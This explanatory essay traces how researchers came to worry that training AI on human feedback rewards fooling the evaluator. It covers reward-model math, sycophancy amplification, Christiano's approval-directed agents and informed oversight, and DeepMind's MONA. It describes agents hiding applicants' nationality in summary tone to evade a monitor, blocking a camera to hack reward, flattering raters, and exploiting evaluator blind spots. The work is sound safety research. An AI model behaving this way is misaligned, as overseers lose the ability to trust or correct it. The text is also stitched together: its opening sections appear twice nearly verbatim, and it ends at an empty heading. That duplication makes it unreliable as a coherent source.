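# How the worry arose that training AI on human feedback rewards fooling the evaluator

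## Human-feedback training and the ways an evaluator can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or human-feedback training, uses people's judgements of AI systems' behaviour to train them. People compare a system's outputs and pick the ones they prefer, and training makes similar outputs more common. AI companies use this method on the language models behind chatbots, and researchers have also used it on simulated robots and AI systems that play video games. The method is appealing because many tasks are easier to judge than to specify. Nobody can write a complete rule for what makes a reply helpful, but most people can compare two replies and choose the better one.

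The same feature has worried AI safety researchers for more than a decade. A system trained this way earns reward for what looks good to its evaluator, meaning the person whose ratings or comparisons go into the training. What looks good to a reasonable evaluator usually is good, but when it isn't, the system still earns the reward.

### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical recipe. The team started with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to continue text, and trained it to follow instructions. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 requests. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people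 will prefer. In the last stage, which involved no human judgement, the language model answered some 31,000 further requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

Reinforcement learning requires judgments of a huge number of outputs, and paying people to make them all would cost far too much. Developers therefore train a reward model on a limited number of human choices and use its predictions for the rest.

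Evaluators do not assign the scores. They only choose, and the training procedure works backwards from the choices to a set of numbers that would explain them. The usual link between the two is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

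If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers A is 50%. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer that chance gets to 100%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method at scale, compared this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, and a score of 8 has no meaning alone.

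Comparisons also don't record how much better one behaviour is than another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which behaviour A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Behaviour B is worth 10, but the evaluator notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise takes it to be worth nothing. Even by the evaluator's own estimates, B is worth more on average (4 against 1), but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model will score A higher.

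Human-feedback training is now one part of a longer process for shaping language models, according to the 2026 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). That process also includes training on tasks where a program can check the answer. A grader is an automated program or model that scores outputs in a person's place. Graders have their own weaknesses, and for style, helpfulness and most open-ended questions, the reward is still ultimately based on what people preferred.

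### A wrong answer that wins

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year a small-town bridge opened. The true answer is 1923. Answer A gives 1911 and adds a fluent sentence about the engineer. Answer B gives the right decade, admits that the exact year is uncertain, and refers the user to the county archive. The evaluator has a couple of minutes and no access to the archive. Over many such cases, evaluators prefer the confident answer, and the reward model ends up scoring A at 8 and B at 6.5.

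With these scores, r_B − r_A is −1.5 and e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the formula's predicted chance that a person prefers the wrong answer is 1/1.22, or about 82%.

If the system starts the reinforcement step giving the confident wrong answer (A) 20% of the time and the honest one (B) 80% of the time, the average score is 6.8. A scores 1.2 above that and B scores 0.3 below it, so the update makes A more likely and B less likely. The same thing happens when the system answers again.

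How far this goes depends on how hard the training pushes. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because without one the system can end up producing nonsense that happens to score well. For an idealised version of training with this penalty, the end point has an exact form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used to study the problem. Each answer's starting share gets multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β measures the strength of the push, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%. For the bridge question that gives:

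| Strength of the push (β) | Share of confident wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 99% |

Even if evaluators choose the honest answer almost one time in five, the trained system may almost never give it. The result also depends on how often the untrained system gave the wrong answer. If it did so 0.1% of the time, a push of strength 1 would raise that only to about 0.4%, but a push of strength 4 would raise it to 29%. If it never gave the wrong answer, the share would stay at zero, because there would be nothing to multiply.

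Neither the developers nor the evaluators in this example wanted wrong dates. The developers wanted helpful answers, the evaluators chose the answers that seemed helpful, and the reward model accurately predicted those choices.

That last point separates this failure from a more familiar one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the reward developers want (here, correctness), the verdict of a human evaluator with limited time, and the score from the automatic stand-in. A system can exploit the stand-in alone, as with the models Lambert mentions that repeat rare words because a quirk in the reward model scores them highly. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want, but anyone who reads the output will see that it is rubbish and can reject it. The bridge answer also fools the human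 evaluator. For this worry, fooling the evaluator means earning a higher rating than the evaluator would give if they knew the relevant facts.

### Random mistakes

Evaluators make different kinds of errors, and how an error affects training depends on its kind. The mildest is a slip, as when a tired contractor clicks the wrong button or stops reading halfway through.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because people keep making errors even when the better option is obvious. Suppose evaluators of the bridge question can look up the date and therefore choose the honest answer 82% of the time. If they instead answered at random one time in ten, that share would fall to about 79%. A reward model that didn't allow for the random answers would estimate the gap between the two answers' scores at 1.3, when the real gap is 1.5. The honest answer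 would still score higher, so training would still favour it. At strength 4, training would reduce the wrong answer from 20% to about 0.14% of replies, compared with 0.06% if evaluators were always attentive.

Evaluators' random mistakes add noise to the reward signal without reversing it, and collecting more comparisons averages them out. This is a large part of why the method works at all. A reward model trained on too few comparisons can fit chance errors as if they were a pattern, but more data fixes that too.

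The standard formula treats every departure from the scores as noise of this kind, including disagreement. Casper and colleagues collect reports in which evaluators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Some of that gap comes from carelessness and some from differing values, and some may come from a minority who noticed an error that everyone else missed. The reward model cannot distinguish these causes, so it favors the majority's judgment.

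### Systematic mistakes that training amplifies

In the original bridge example, the evaluators all tend to favor the confident answer because none of them can check the date and confidence is persuasive. A thousand more evaluators in the same position would make the same choice, so more data would only help the reward model estimate their mistaken preference more precisely.

Evaluators make the same mistakes for ordinary reasons. They work under time pressure and are often paid by the item. They may see only part of a system's relevant work, and their ratings can depend only on that part. Sometimes the task is too hard. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. People also like agreement, fluency and length. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method,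 already conceded that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

Casper and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. They class simple human mistakes as tractable, meaning that better practice within human-feedback training could address them. They class the problem that people can be misled as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a method that is no longer human-feedback training. The distinction isn't perfectly clean because, as they note, different evaluators can also make the same careless mistakes.

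There is direct evidence that a shared bias gets amplified. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For every question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. To apply a simple form of optimization pressure, they then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers increased agreement with false beliefs where the reward model favoured agreement, and reduced it where the reward model favoured correction.

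I find it easy to overlook the second half of that result.

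## Human-feedback training and the ways an evaluator can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or human-feedback training, trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. People compare a system's outputs and pick the ones they prefer, and training makes similar outputs more common. AI companies use the method on the language models behind chatbots, and researchers have also used it on simulated robots and programs that play video games. The method is appealing because many tasks are easier to judge than to specify. For example, nobody can write a complete rule for a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer.

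The same feature has worried AI safety researchers for more than a decade. A system trained this way earns reward for what looks good to its evaluator, the person whose ratings or comparisons are used in training. What looks good to a reasonable evaluator usually is good, but sometimes it isn't, and the system is rewarded anyway.

### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical recipe. To turn GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to continue text, into one that follows instructions, the team hired 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 requests. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will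 prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered some 31,000 further requests, the reward model scored the answers without any human judgement, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

Reinforcement learning needs judgments on a huge number of outputs, and paying people to judge every one would be far too expensive. Developers instead train the reward model on a limited number of human choices, and it predicts how people would judge the other outputs.

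Evaluators do not assign the scores. They only choose, and the training procedure works backwards from the choices to a set of numbers that would explain them. The usual link between the two is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

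If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers A is 50%. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer that chance gets to 100%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced the method at scale. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 8 means nothing on its own.

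Comparisons also don't record how strongly the evaluator prefers one behaviour to another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which behaviour A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Behaviour B is worth 10 when the evaluator notices its value, which happens 40% of the time, and otherwise seems worth nothing. Even counting only the value that the evaluator notices, B averages 4 against A's 1. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model will score A higher.

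Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with revisions into 2026) describes human-feedback training as now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Graders, the automated programs or models that score outputs in place of a person, have weaknesses of their own. But for style, helpfulness and most open-ended questions, no program can check the answer, so the reward still depends on people's preferences.

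### A wrong answer that wins

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year a small-town bridge opened. The correct answer is 1923. Answer A gives 1911, with a fluent sentence about the engineer. Answer B gives the right decade, with a note that the exact year is uncertain and a reference to the county archive. The evaluator has a couple of minutes and no access to the archive. Over many cases like this one, evaluators choose the confident answer, and the reward model ends up scoring A at 8 and B at 6.5.

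With these scores, the gap r_B − r_A in the formula is −1.5, and e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the wrong answer is 1/1.22, or about 82%.

Suppose the system starts out giving the confident wrong answer (A) 20% of the time and the honest one (B) 80% of the time. The average score is then 6.8. A scores 1.2 above that and B scores 0.3 below it, so the reinforcement step makes A more likely and B less likely. The same thing happens when the system answers again.

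How far this goes depends on how hard the training pushes. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because without one the system can end up producing nonsense that happens to score well. For an idealised version of training with this penalty the end point has an exact form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used to study the problem. Training multiplies each answer's starting share by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures the strength of the push, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. For the bridge question, if these two answers are the only ones, that gives:

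| Strength of the push (β) | Share of confident wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 99% |

Even when evaluators choose the honest answer almost one time in five, training can produce a system that almost never gives it. The result also depends on how often the untrained system gives the wrong answer. If it did so one time in a thousand, a push of strength 1 would raise that to only about 0.4%, but a push of strength 4 would raise it to 29%. If it never gave the wrong answer, the share would stay at zero, because the push only multiplies what is already there.

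No one in this example wanted wrong dates. The developers wanted helpful answers, the evaluators chose the answers that seemed helpful, and the reward model predicted those choices accurately.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the reward the developers want (here, correctness), the verdict of a human evaluator with limited time, and the score from the reward model that stands in for the evaluator. A system can exploit the reward model without fooling the evaluator. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare word fragments because a quirk in the reward model scores them highly. This is reward hacking, high reward earned in a way the designers did not want, but anyone who reads the output can see that it is rubbish and reject it. The bridge answer fools the evaluator too. Fooling the evaluator means earning a higher rating than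 the evaluator would give if they knew the relevant facts, whether or not the system intends it.

### Random mistakes

Evaluators make different kinds of errors, and the effect on training depends on the kind. The mildest is a careless mistake, as when a tired contractor clicks the wrong button or stops reading halfway through.

Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because people keep making errors even when the better option is obvious. If the evaluators in the bridge example could look up the date and therefore chose the honest answer 82% of the time, answering at random one time in ten would lower that share to about 79%. A reward model that made no allowance for the random answers would infer a gap of 1.3 between the two answers' scores, when the real gap is 1.5. Training would still push towards the honest answer, because it scores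 higher. At strength 4, the wrong answer would fall from 20% to about 0.14% of replies, compared with 0.06% if the evaluators were always attentive.

Random mistakes weaken the signal without reversing it, and they average out over enough comparisons. With too few comparisons, a reward model can fit chance errors as if they were a pattern, but more data can fix this.

The standard formula treats every departure from the scores as noise of this kind, including disagreement. Casper and colleagues collect reports in which evaluators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differing values, and some may come from a minority who noticed an error that everyone else missed. The reward model treats all of these alike and learns to favor the majority's choice.

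### Systematic mistakes that training amplifies

In the original bridge example, the evaluators tend to favor the confident answer because confidence is persuasive and none of them can check the date. A thousand more evaluators in the same position would do the same, so more data would only help the reward model estimate their mistaken preference more precisely.

Evaluators make the same mistakes for ordinary reasons. They have limited time, and those paid by the item have a reason to hurry. They may not see all of a system's work, and their ratings can only depend on the part they see. Sometimes the task is too hard. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the method, already conceded that the algorithm performs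 only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction. They class simple human mistakes as tractable, meaning that better practice within human-feedback training could address them. A system's ability to mislead its evaluators is, in their terms, a fundamental limitation, and fully solving it would require another method. The distinction isn't perfectly clean because, as they note, careless mistakes can also be correlated across evaluators.

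Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimisation amplifies this kind of bias. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For every question they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. They then optimised for the reward models' scores by drawing several answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers increased agreement with false beliefs where the reward model favoured agreement, and reduced it where the reward model favoured correction.

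The pressure strengthens whatever scores well, including good judgement, and on most of those questions the correction scored higher. But Shapira and colleagues measured reward models and did not question the evaluators behind them, so the inference from a biased reward model to biased evaluators rests on their theory, which assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. A real reward model can also become biased by fitting its data badly.

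This mechanism doesn't require the system to know anything about evaluators. A simple feedback process, like a thermostat's, could lead the system to give more confident answers because confident answers scored well.

### Exploiting a mistake knowingly

A system could also get the bridge question wrong on purpose. Suppose it represents its evaluators internally as people who have two minutes, have no archive, and like a precise date. It doesn't know the exact year, predicts that an invented one will pass, and answers 1911 for that reason. Here the system uses the evaluators' weakness to choose its answer, whereas in the systematic case the weakness affected the system only through the rewards.

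Both systems behave the same way on the bridge question, so the evaluator would rate them the same. Their behavior should differ if the question comes from the county archivist, who will catch the error. A system that is confident out of habit should still sound confident, while one that is exploiting a known weakness in the evaluator should become careful as soon as it learns who is asking.

Even that test can mislead. If evaluators caught errors about famous bridges but missed errors about obscure ones, reinforcement alone would make a system careful about the famous ones and careless about the rest, even if it had no model of the evaluators. To find out whether it has such a model, one needs a situation that training never covered, such as a new evaluator whom the system knows only from a description.

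Much of the published evidence does not settle whether a model knows it is misleading its evaluator, and the terms researchers use can obscure this. Wen and colleagues, for instance, call the behaviour they study "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", meaning unintended by the developers, and implies nothing about what the model knew. Casper and colleagues come closer to describing knowing deception when they cite a scenario in which a system trained on human feedback comes to pursue the mechanism that hands out the reward instead of the goal its developers intended. That scenario was hypothetical, and knowing deception entered the debate mainly as an argument about more advanced AI.

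The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More comparisons help against slips, but evaluators who share a blind spot need better information or more time. A system that models its evaluators may respond to better-informed ones by looking for whatever they still cannot check, and its good behaviour under inspection is then much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### The worry in brief

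Human-feedback training rewards a system for fooling its evaluators wherever that is easier than doing the task well, and the reward can become more misleading as systems take on work that people find harder to judge. Researchers have held some version of this view since 2014, but it has changed in four ways. The worry about who is fooled has spread from paid evaluators to the chatbot's own users and the automated graders that stand in for people. The kind of deception researchers describe has gone from a misleading appearance to a deliberate strategy. The evidence has moved from thought experiments to tests on commercial systems, and the feared outcome has grown from a badly trained robot to people losing control of advanced AI.

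## Approval-directed agents, 2014–2015

Long before anyone trained AI systems on human ratings, people worried that such systems would please humans in the wrong way. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and take that happiness as their reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied in 2008 that a powerful enough machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligent machine would hardly mistake a picture for a person. Yudkowsky answered that it could see the difference and still have learned, from its examples, a reward that both pictures and people satisfy. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of failure perverse instantiation. In his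 examples, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins, and one with the goal of making them happy puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains.

The machines in these stories all pursue a badly described outcome. In December 2014 Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, proposed AI systems that would not pursue outcomes.

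### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's essay, which survives as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, describes an AI system called Arthur and a human evaluator called Hugh, whom Christiano called the overseer. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after thinking for hours, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur mostly has to predict these ratings instead of receiving them from Hugh.

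A chess program with the goal of winning plays the moves that win, whereas Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think good. Arthur passes over a brilliant move if Hugh could never see the point of it, and he also misses any move he fails to find himself. Christiano concluded that the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability".

Christiano gave several reasons for Hugh to use Arthur rather than do the work himself. The Hugh in the rule is hypothetical, so the real Hugh can be on the beach while a hundred Arthurs predict his ratings. The imagined Hugh can have hours for each decision, along with powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also judge much smaller decisions. If he rates how a chess program explores possible continuations, and not only the move it plays, many small choices that he understands can add up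 to play far better than his own. One Arthur can also advise Hugh on how to oversee the next, more capable one, so that Hugh's oversight improves as the Arthurs do.

Even if Hugh never makes a mistake, he has to choose his rating scale carefully. Suppose Arthur reaches a bridge and thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano wanted Hugh to judge the action by what Arthur could have known, and to make the ratings reflect the stakes. If driving onto a failing bridge scored −100 and stopping at a sound one scored 0.9, the expected rating would be about −0.01 for driving and 0.9 for stopping.

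### Failing gracefully

Christiano claimed that this design would "fail gracefully" if people specified it slightly wrong. In his example, Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions after only a glance. Arthur, the AI agent, then does slack work, which Hugh notices and fixes. An AI system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem and resist correction. If Arthur turns out to be cleverer than Hugh expected, the worst result is that some of his intelligence is wasted.

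The apathetic Hugh is the easy case, because his mistakes are mostly random. If Hugh has a blind spot, Arthur will keep choosing the bad actions that fall into it. Christiano predicted that people would notice mistakes quickly, a forecast that public chatbots tested a decade later. He made an exception for cases where Hugh "deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake". But an agent that maximises Hugh's ratings will favour concealment even if Hugh never chose it, because a failure he can see earns a lower rating than one he can't.

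Arthur still differs from a goal-directed agent because he has no stake in staying as he is. If Hugh would approve of a repair or a shutdown, Arthur accepts it.

### Why Arthur would leave the ratings alone

Christiano sketched several ways to define Hugh's approval, of which learning from examples was closest to later practice. At each step, Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give each available action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Hugh sometimes goes back and enters a real rating, and Arthur learns from it.

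An agent that maximises its total reward over its lifetime has a reason to manipulate Hugh. Christiano's example was AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect reward-maximiser, which would learn that its reward is whatever Hugh types in and would then try to influence what he types. Christiano thought Arthur would not do this, because Arthur doesn't add up ratings over time. Suppose Arthur could flatter Hugh at breakfast and so make him more generous for the rest of the day. A lifetime maximiser would have a reason to flatter him for the sake of the later ratings. Arthur considers only how Hugh would rate the flattery itself, compared with the other things Arthur could do at breakfast.

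Christiano qualified this in a parenthesis. The rating Hugh later enters depends on what Arthur does now, so Arthur's prediction of the rating depends on his prediction of his own behaviour. These predictions can be self-fulfilling. If Arthur expects to do something that will change Hugh's mind, he should also expect the changed Hugh to do the rating, and the changed Hugh may well approve.

Christiano also saw that the overseer itself might deceive Hugh. If Hugh accidentally specifies the wrong overseer, and that overseer is a rational agent with its own aims, it will approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, since otherwise he would notice the bug and fix it. Christiano didn't think this was very likely, because a botched attempt to specify Hugh would probably produce nonsense rather than a different intelligence as capable as Hugh.

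### Actions that Hugh misunderstands

The essay states the worry most directly in a passage about Arthur's internal workings. Christiano wrote that "Hugh might incorrectly rate some actions highly, because he doesn't understand them", and that an agent that maximises Hugh's approval might find and take those actions.

Choosing the action Hugh would rate highest makes Arthur likely to pick one that Hugh misjudges. Suppose Arthur considers a thousand actions. Hugh would rate 999 of them correctly, none above 0.9, but would give one harmful action 0.95 because he misreads it. Arthur will always take the harmful action because it has the highest rating, even though Hugh is wrong about only one action in a thousand. A more capable Arthur considers more actions and so finds more of Hugh's mistakes.

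Christiano responded by applying the rule to Arthur's thinking as well as his actions. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, not because it helps find a highly rated action. Such an agent, which Christiano called internally approval-directed, would not try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, because looking for something Hugh will misjudge is itself a step in its thinking, and Hugh would rate that step badly.

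This deals with a system that knowingly exploits its evaluators, provided Hugh can recognise when it is searching for ways to exploit him. But he now has to rate the steps, and he can misunderstand a step as easily as an action. A search for weak points in his judgement might look like an ordinary attempt to predict what he wants, since both involve modelling him closely. Christiano's defence would be that small steps are easier to judge than whole actions. That is plausible for a calculation laid out in words, but much less so for the billions of small numerical operations inside a neural network, which nobody rates one at a time.

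Internal approval also doesn't help much when no one is exploiting anything. The chatbot that gives a confident wrong date for the small-town bridge could have recalled a vague association and put it in a fluent sentence. Hugh might approve of both steps, and the date would still be wrong.

Christiano conceded that some approaches to AI probably could not produce an approval-directed agent. If developers search through possible agents as black boxes and keep those that score best on some measure of approval, they have no control over what happens inside the agents. He expected the selected agents to be optimised for the measure. They also might not seek approval outside the test cases, just as humans, whom evolution selected for reproduction, do not reliably maximise their number of children. He found such a search worrying for any approach to AI safety and thought it unlikely but possible.

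That forecast has not held up. Human-feedback training adjusts a large network towards whatever scores higher, and the scores don't measure how the network got there, so it has the feature that worried Christiano. He changed his mind within about two years. In notes added to the essay, he wrote that one probably could build approval-directed agents out of powerful black-box search, and that his priority was now either to handle that case or to identify exactly what prevented it.

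Christiano's follow-up on Arbital about a year after the first essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, was already less reassuring about Arthur's internal decisions. It said developers could judge each decision by whether it raises the rating of Arthur's final action, or give each kind of decision its own rating function. Christiano preferred separate ratings because they would let Hugh judge the reasoning itself. But he noted that the usual method of training neural networks, which works backwards from the final score to adjust each part, might amount to judging everything by the final action if its shortcuts were too crude. Arthur's internal workings would then serve the final rating, including any part of it that Hugh gets wrong.

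Christiano had also stopped relying on a purely hypothetical Hugh. Training a system on approval with the methods of the day required a real person to rate its actions, and he wrote that this person would get perhaps a week with some AI assistants instead of unlimited reflection. In 2014 he had written that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh, but he now wrote that a system trained on real ratings has an incentive to manipulate them. The incentive is narrower than in the goal-directed case, because it applies only when a human looks at a proposed action and not when the system carries the action out. Even so, Christiano wrote, training would optimise the proposals so that merely viewing them distorts the human's judgement. He said some researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

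Christiano proposed a more modest requirement for the overseer. If an AI system must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, the overseer only needs to judge which box is more likely to hold it, given the system's evidence and at least as much time to think. The overseer doesn't need to find out where the diamond is. This means the overseer must know everything the system knows, but doesn't need to know anything more. Christiano later called the problem of giving people that knowledge informed oversight.

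### A descendant in 2025

A team at Google DeepMind later turned a rule similar to Arthur's into a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), and ran it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites Christiano's essay as setting out a similar target.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to the reward it earns at once plus all the rewards that follow from it. In a task with T steps, the action at step i gets credit for

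r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

MONA cuts this off after the first term and adds an overseer's opinion:

r_i + A_i

Here A_i is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Because the optimisation is short-sighted and the foresight comes from the overseer, the agent has no incentive for what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking. In such a hack, an early action, like the flattery at breakfast, earns little by itself but makes a later reward easier to get.

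One of their three experiments concerned loans. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, read an invented application for a $5,000 loan, wrote a summary of it, and then had to accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. A second model read the summary and penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision 100% of the time, with every applicant to accept being Welsh and every applicant to reject being English. Whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the right decision 70% of the time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

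The agent with ordinary training scored above 0.4, and its penalties for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 on a scale that runs to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, making the same finances sound more doubtful for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to it. MONA did not reward the summary based on the later decision, so training never reinforced a summary for carrying a hidden signal.

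The monitor may have had little to do with this behavior. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. This run doesn't affect the main comparison, because the two agents received identical rewards and differed only in whether earlier steps got credit for later rewards.

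MONA works because it shares Arthur's limitation. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on an actual result. A separate, unchanging model read the summary and made a decision, and the summary earned approval if that decision scored well, but the hidden signal came back. The overseer therefore has to approve what seems good to them rather than what turns out to score well, which lowers performance when they can't imagine why an action would work. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first, and MONA would have had trouble learning it. The researchers advise against using MONA on present systems, where they think the risks don't justify the loss in performance.

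Much also depends on how good the approval is. In another of the experiments, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, and a camera is supposed to end the game after the first. The agent can hack the game by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent researcher's follow-up, reports from the team's released data that ordinary training produced the hack 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. But that approval came from a calculation of the ideal way to play. When Heath substituted approval that a simple model had learned from examples, his best run still showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. His training runs were a few thousand steps at most, compared with about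 a million in the original, and he points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

### Errors that pay within one step

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. Under the same theorem, it still has an incentive to control the approval of its current action, for instance by making a human rater believe the action will turn out well.

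David Lindner, one of the MONA team, defended this trade-off in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. He argued that a system has less room for trickery in one step than in ten, and that people can detect and patch single-step hacks more easily. In the team's own coding task, for example, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty on long programs limited this.

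Filan was sceptical, and raised an objection that the researcher Richard Ngo had made to short-sighted training in 2020. Overseers decide whether to approve a step by imagining where it leads, and they can get that wrong. If an AI system starts writing a book that will turn into propaganda, an overseer who foresees a best-seller but not the propaganda will approve the first paragraph for the wrong reason. Lindner accepted that this could happen. He and Filan agreed that the danger comes from an overseer who knows enough to foresee that a plan will succeed but not enough to see how. An overseer who foresees neither has no special reason to approve, and one who foresees both will object. Lindner thought the dangerous combination was rare, but he admitted that a prediction market could produce it, because some traders would see that a plan was going to score well and bet on it without saying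 why.

None of this helps with the bridge question. The chatbot gives one reply and the evaluator rates it, so there are no later rewards for MONA to cut off. MONA then works the same way as ordinary training, and the confident wrong date still gets the higher rating. Farquhar and colleagues class sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, as a single-step hack that MONA cannot solve. They advise making each step no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately, but a single date is about as small as a step can get, and the evaluator can't judge it.

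## Informed oversight and the problem lists of 2016

Christiano's example of the two boxes assumed an overseer who knew everything the AI system knew. In March 2016 he turned that assumption into a research problem, informed oversight. An agent A produces an answer, and a more capable agent B scores it. B could be a person, or a person working with other AI systems. A's reward is B's score, so B wants to score in a way that makes honest effort A's best strategy. Christiano argued that A can sometimes get a high score by cheating, even though B is more capable, because A noticed something while producing its answer that B doesn't know.

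### The copied picture

Suppose a client asks A for an original picture, and A slightly alters an existing one. A had to look at only one picture, but to establish that the result is original, B has to consider every picture that A might have used. If there are ten million of them and B has time to compare a thousand picked at random, B has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the source, and being smarter than A doesn't shorten the search much.

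B therefore has to rate the picture on how good it looks, and a good picture with small changes still looks good. If A draws badly, its copies will get higher ratings than its original work, and training will push it towards copying.

According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, B's scores would be safe even if B made mistakes, as long as A couldn't predict them. A's best plan would then be to aim for an answer with a high true value. But if A can tell that B overrates copies of obscure pictures, its best plan is to copy one. The condition also fails for the bridge question, because a system that has seen enough ratings can predict that evaluators will overrate a confident date.

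B can be smarter than A and still fail the condition, because A has thoughts while choosing its answer that B never has. In one of Arbital's examples, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and shows B only part of the grid. That part is a good answer if it belongs to some full solution, and A knows that it does. B can find solutions too, but most of them don't match A's part, so B can't use them to judge whether it is sound.

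### One query against a million

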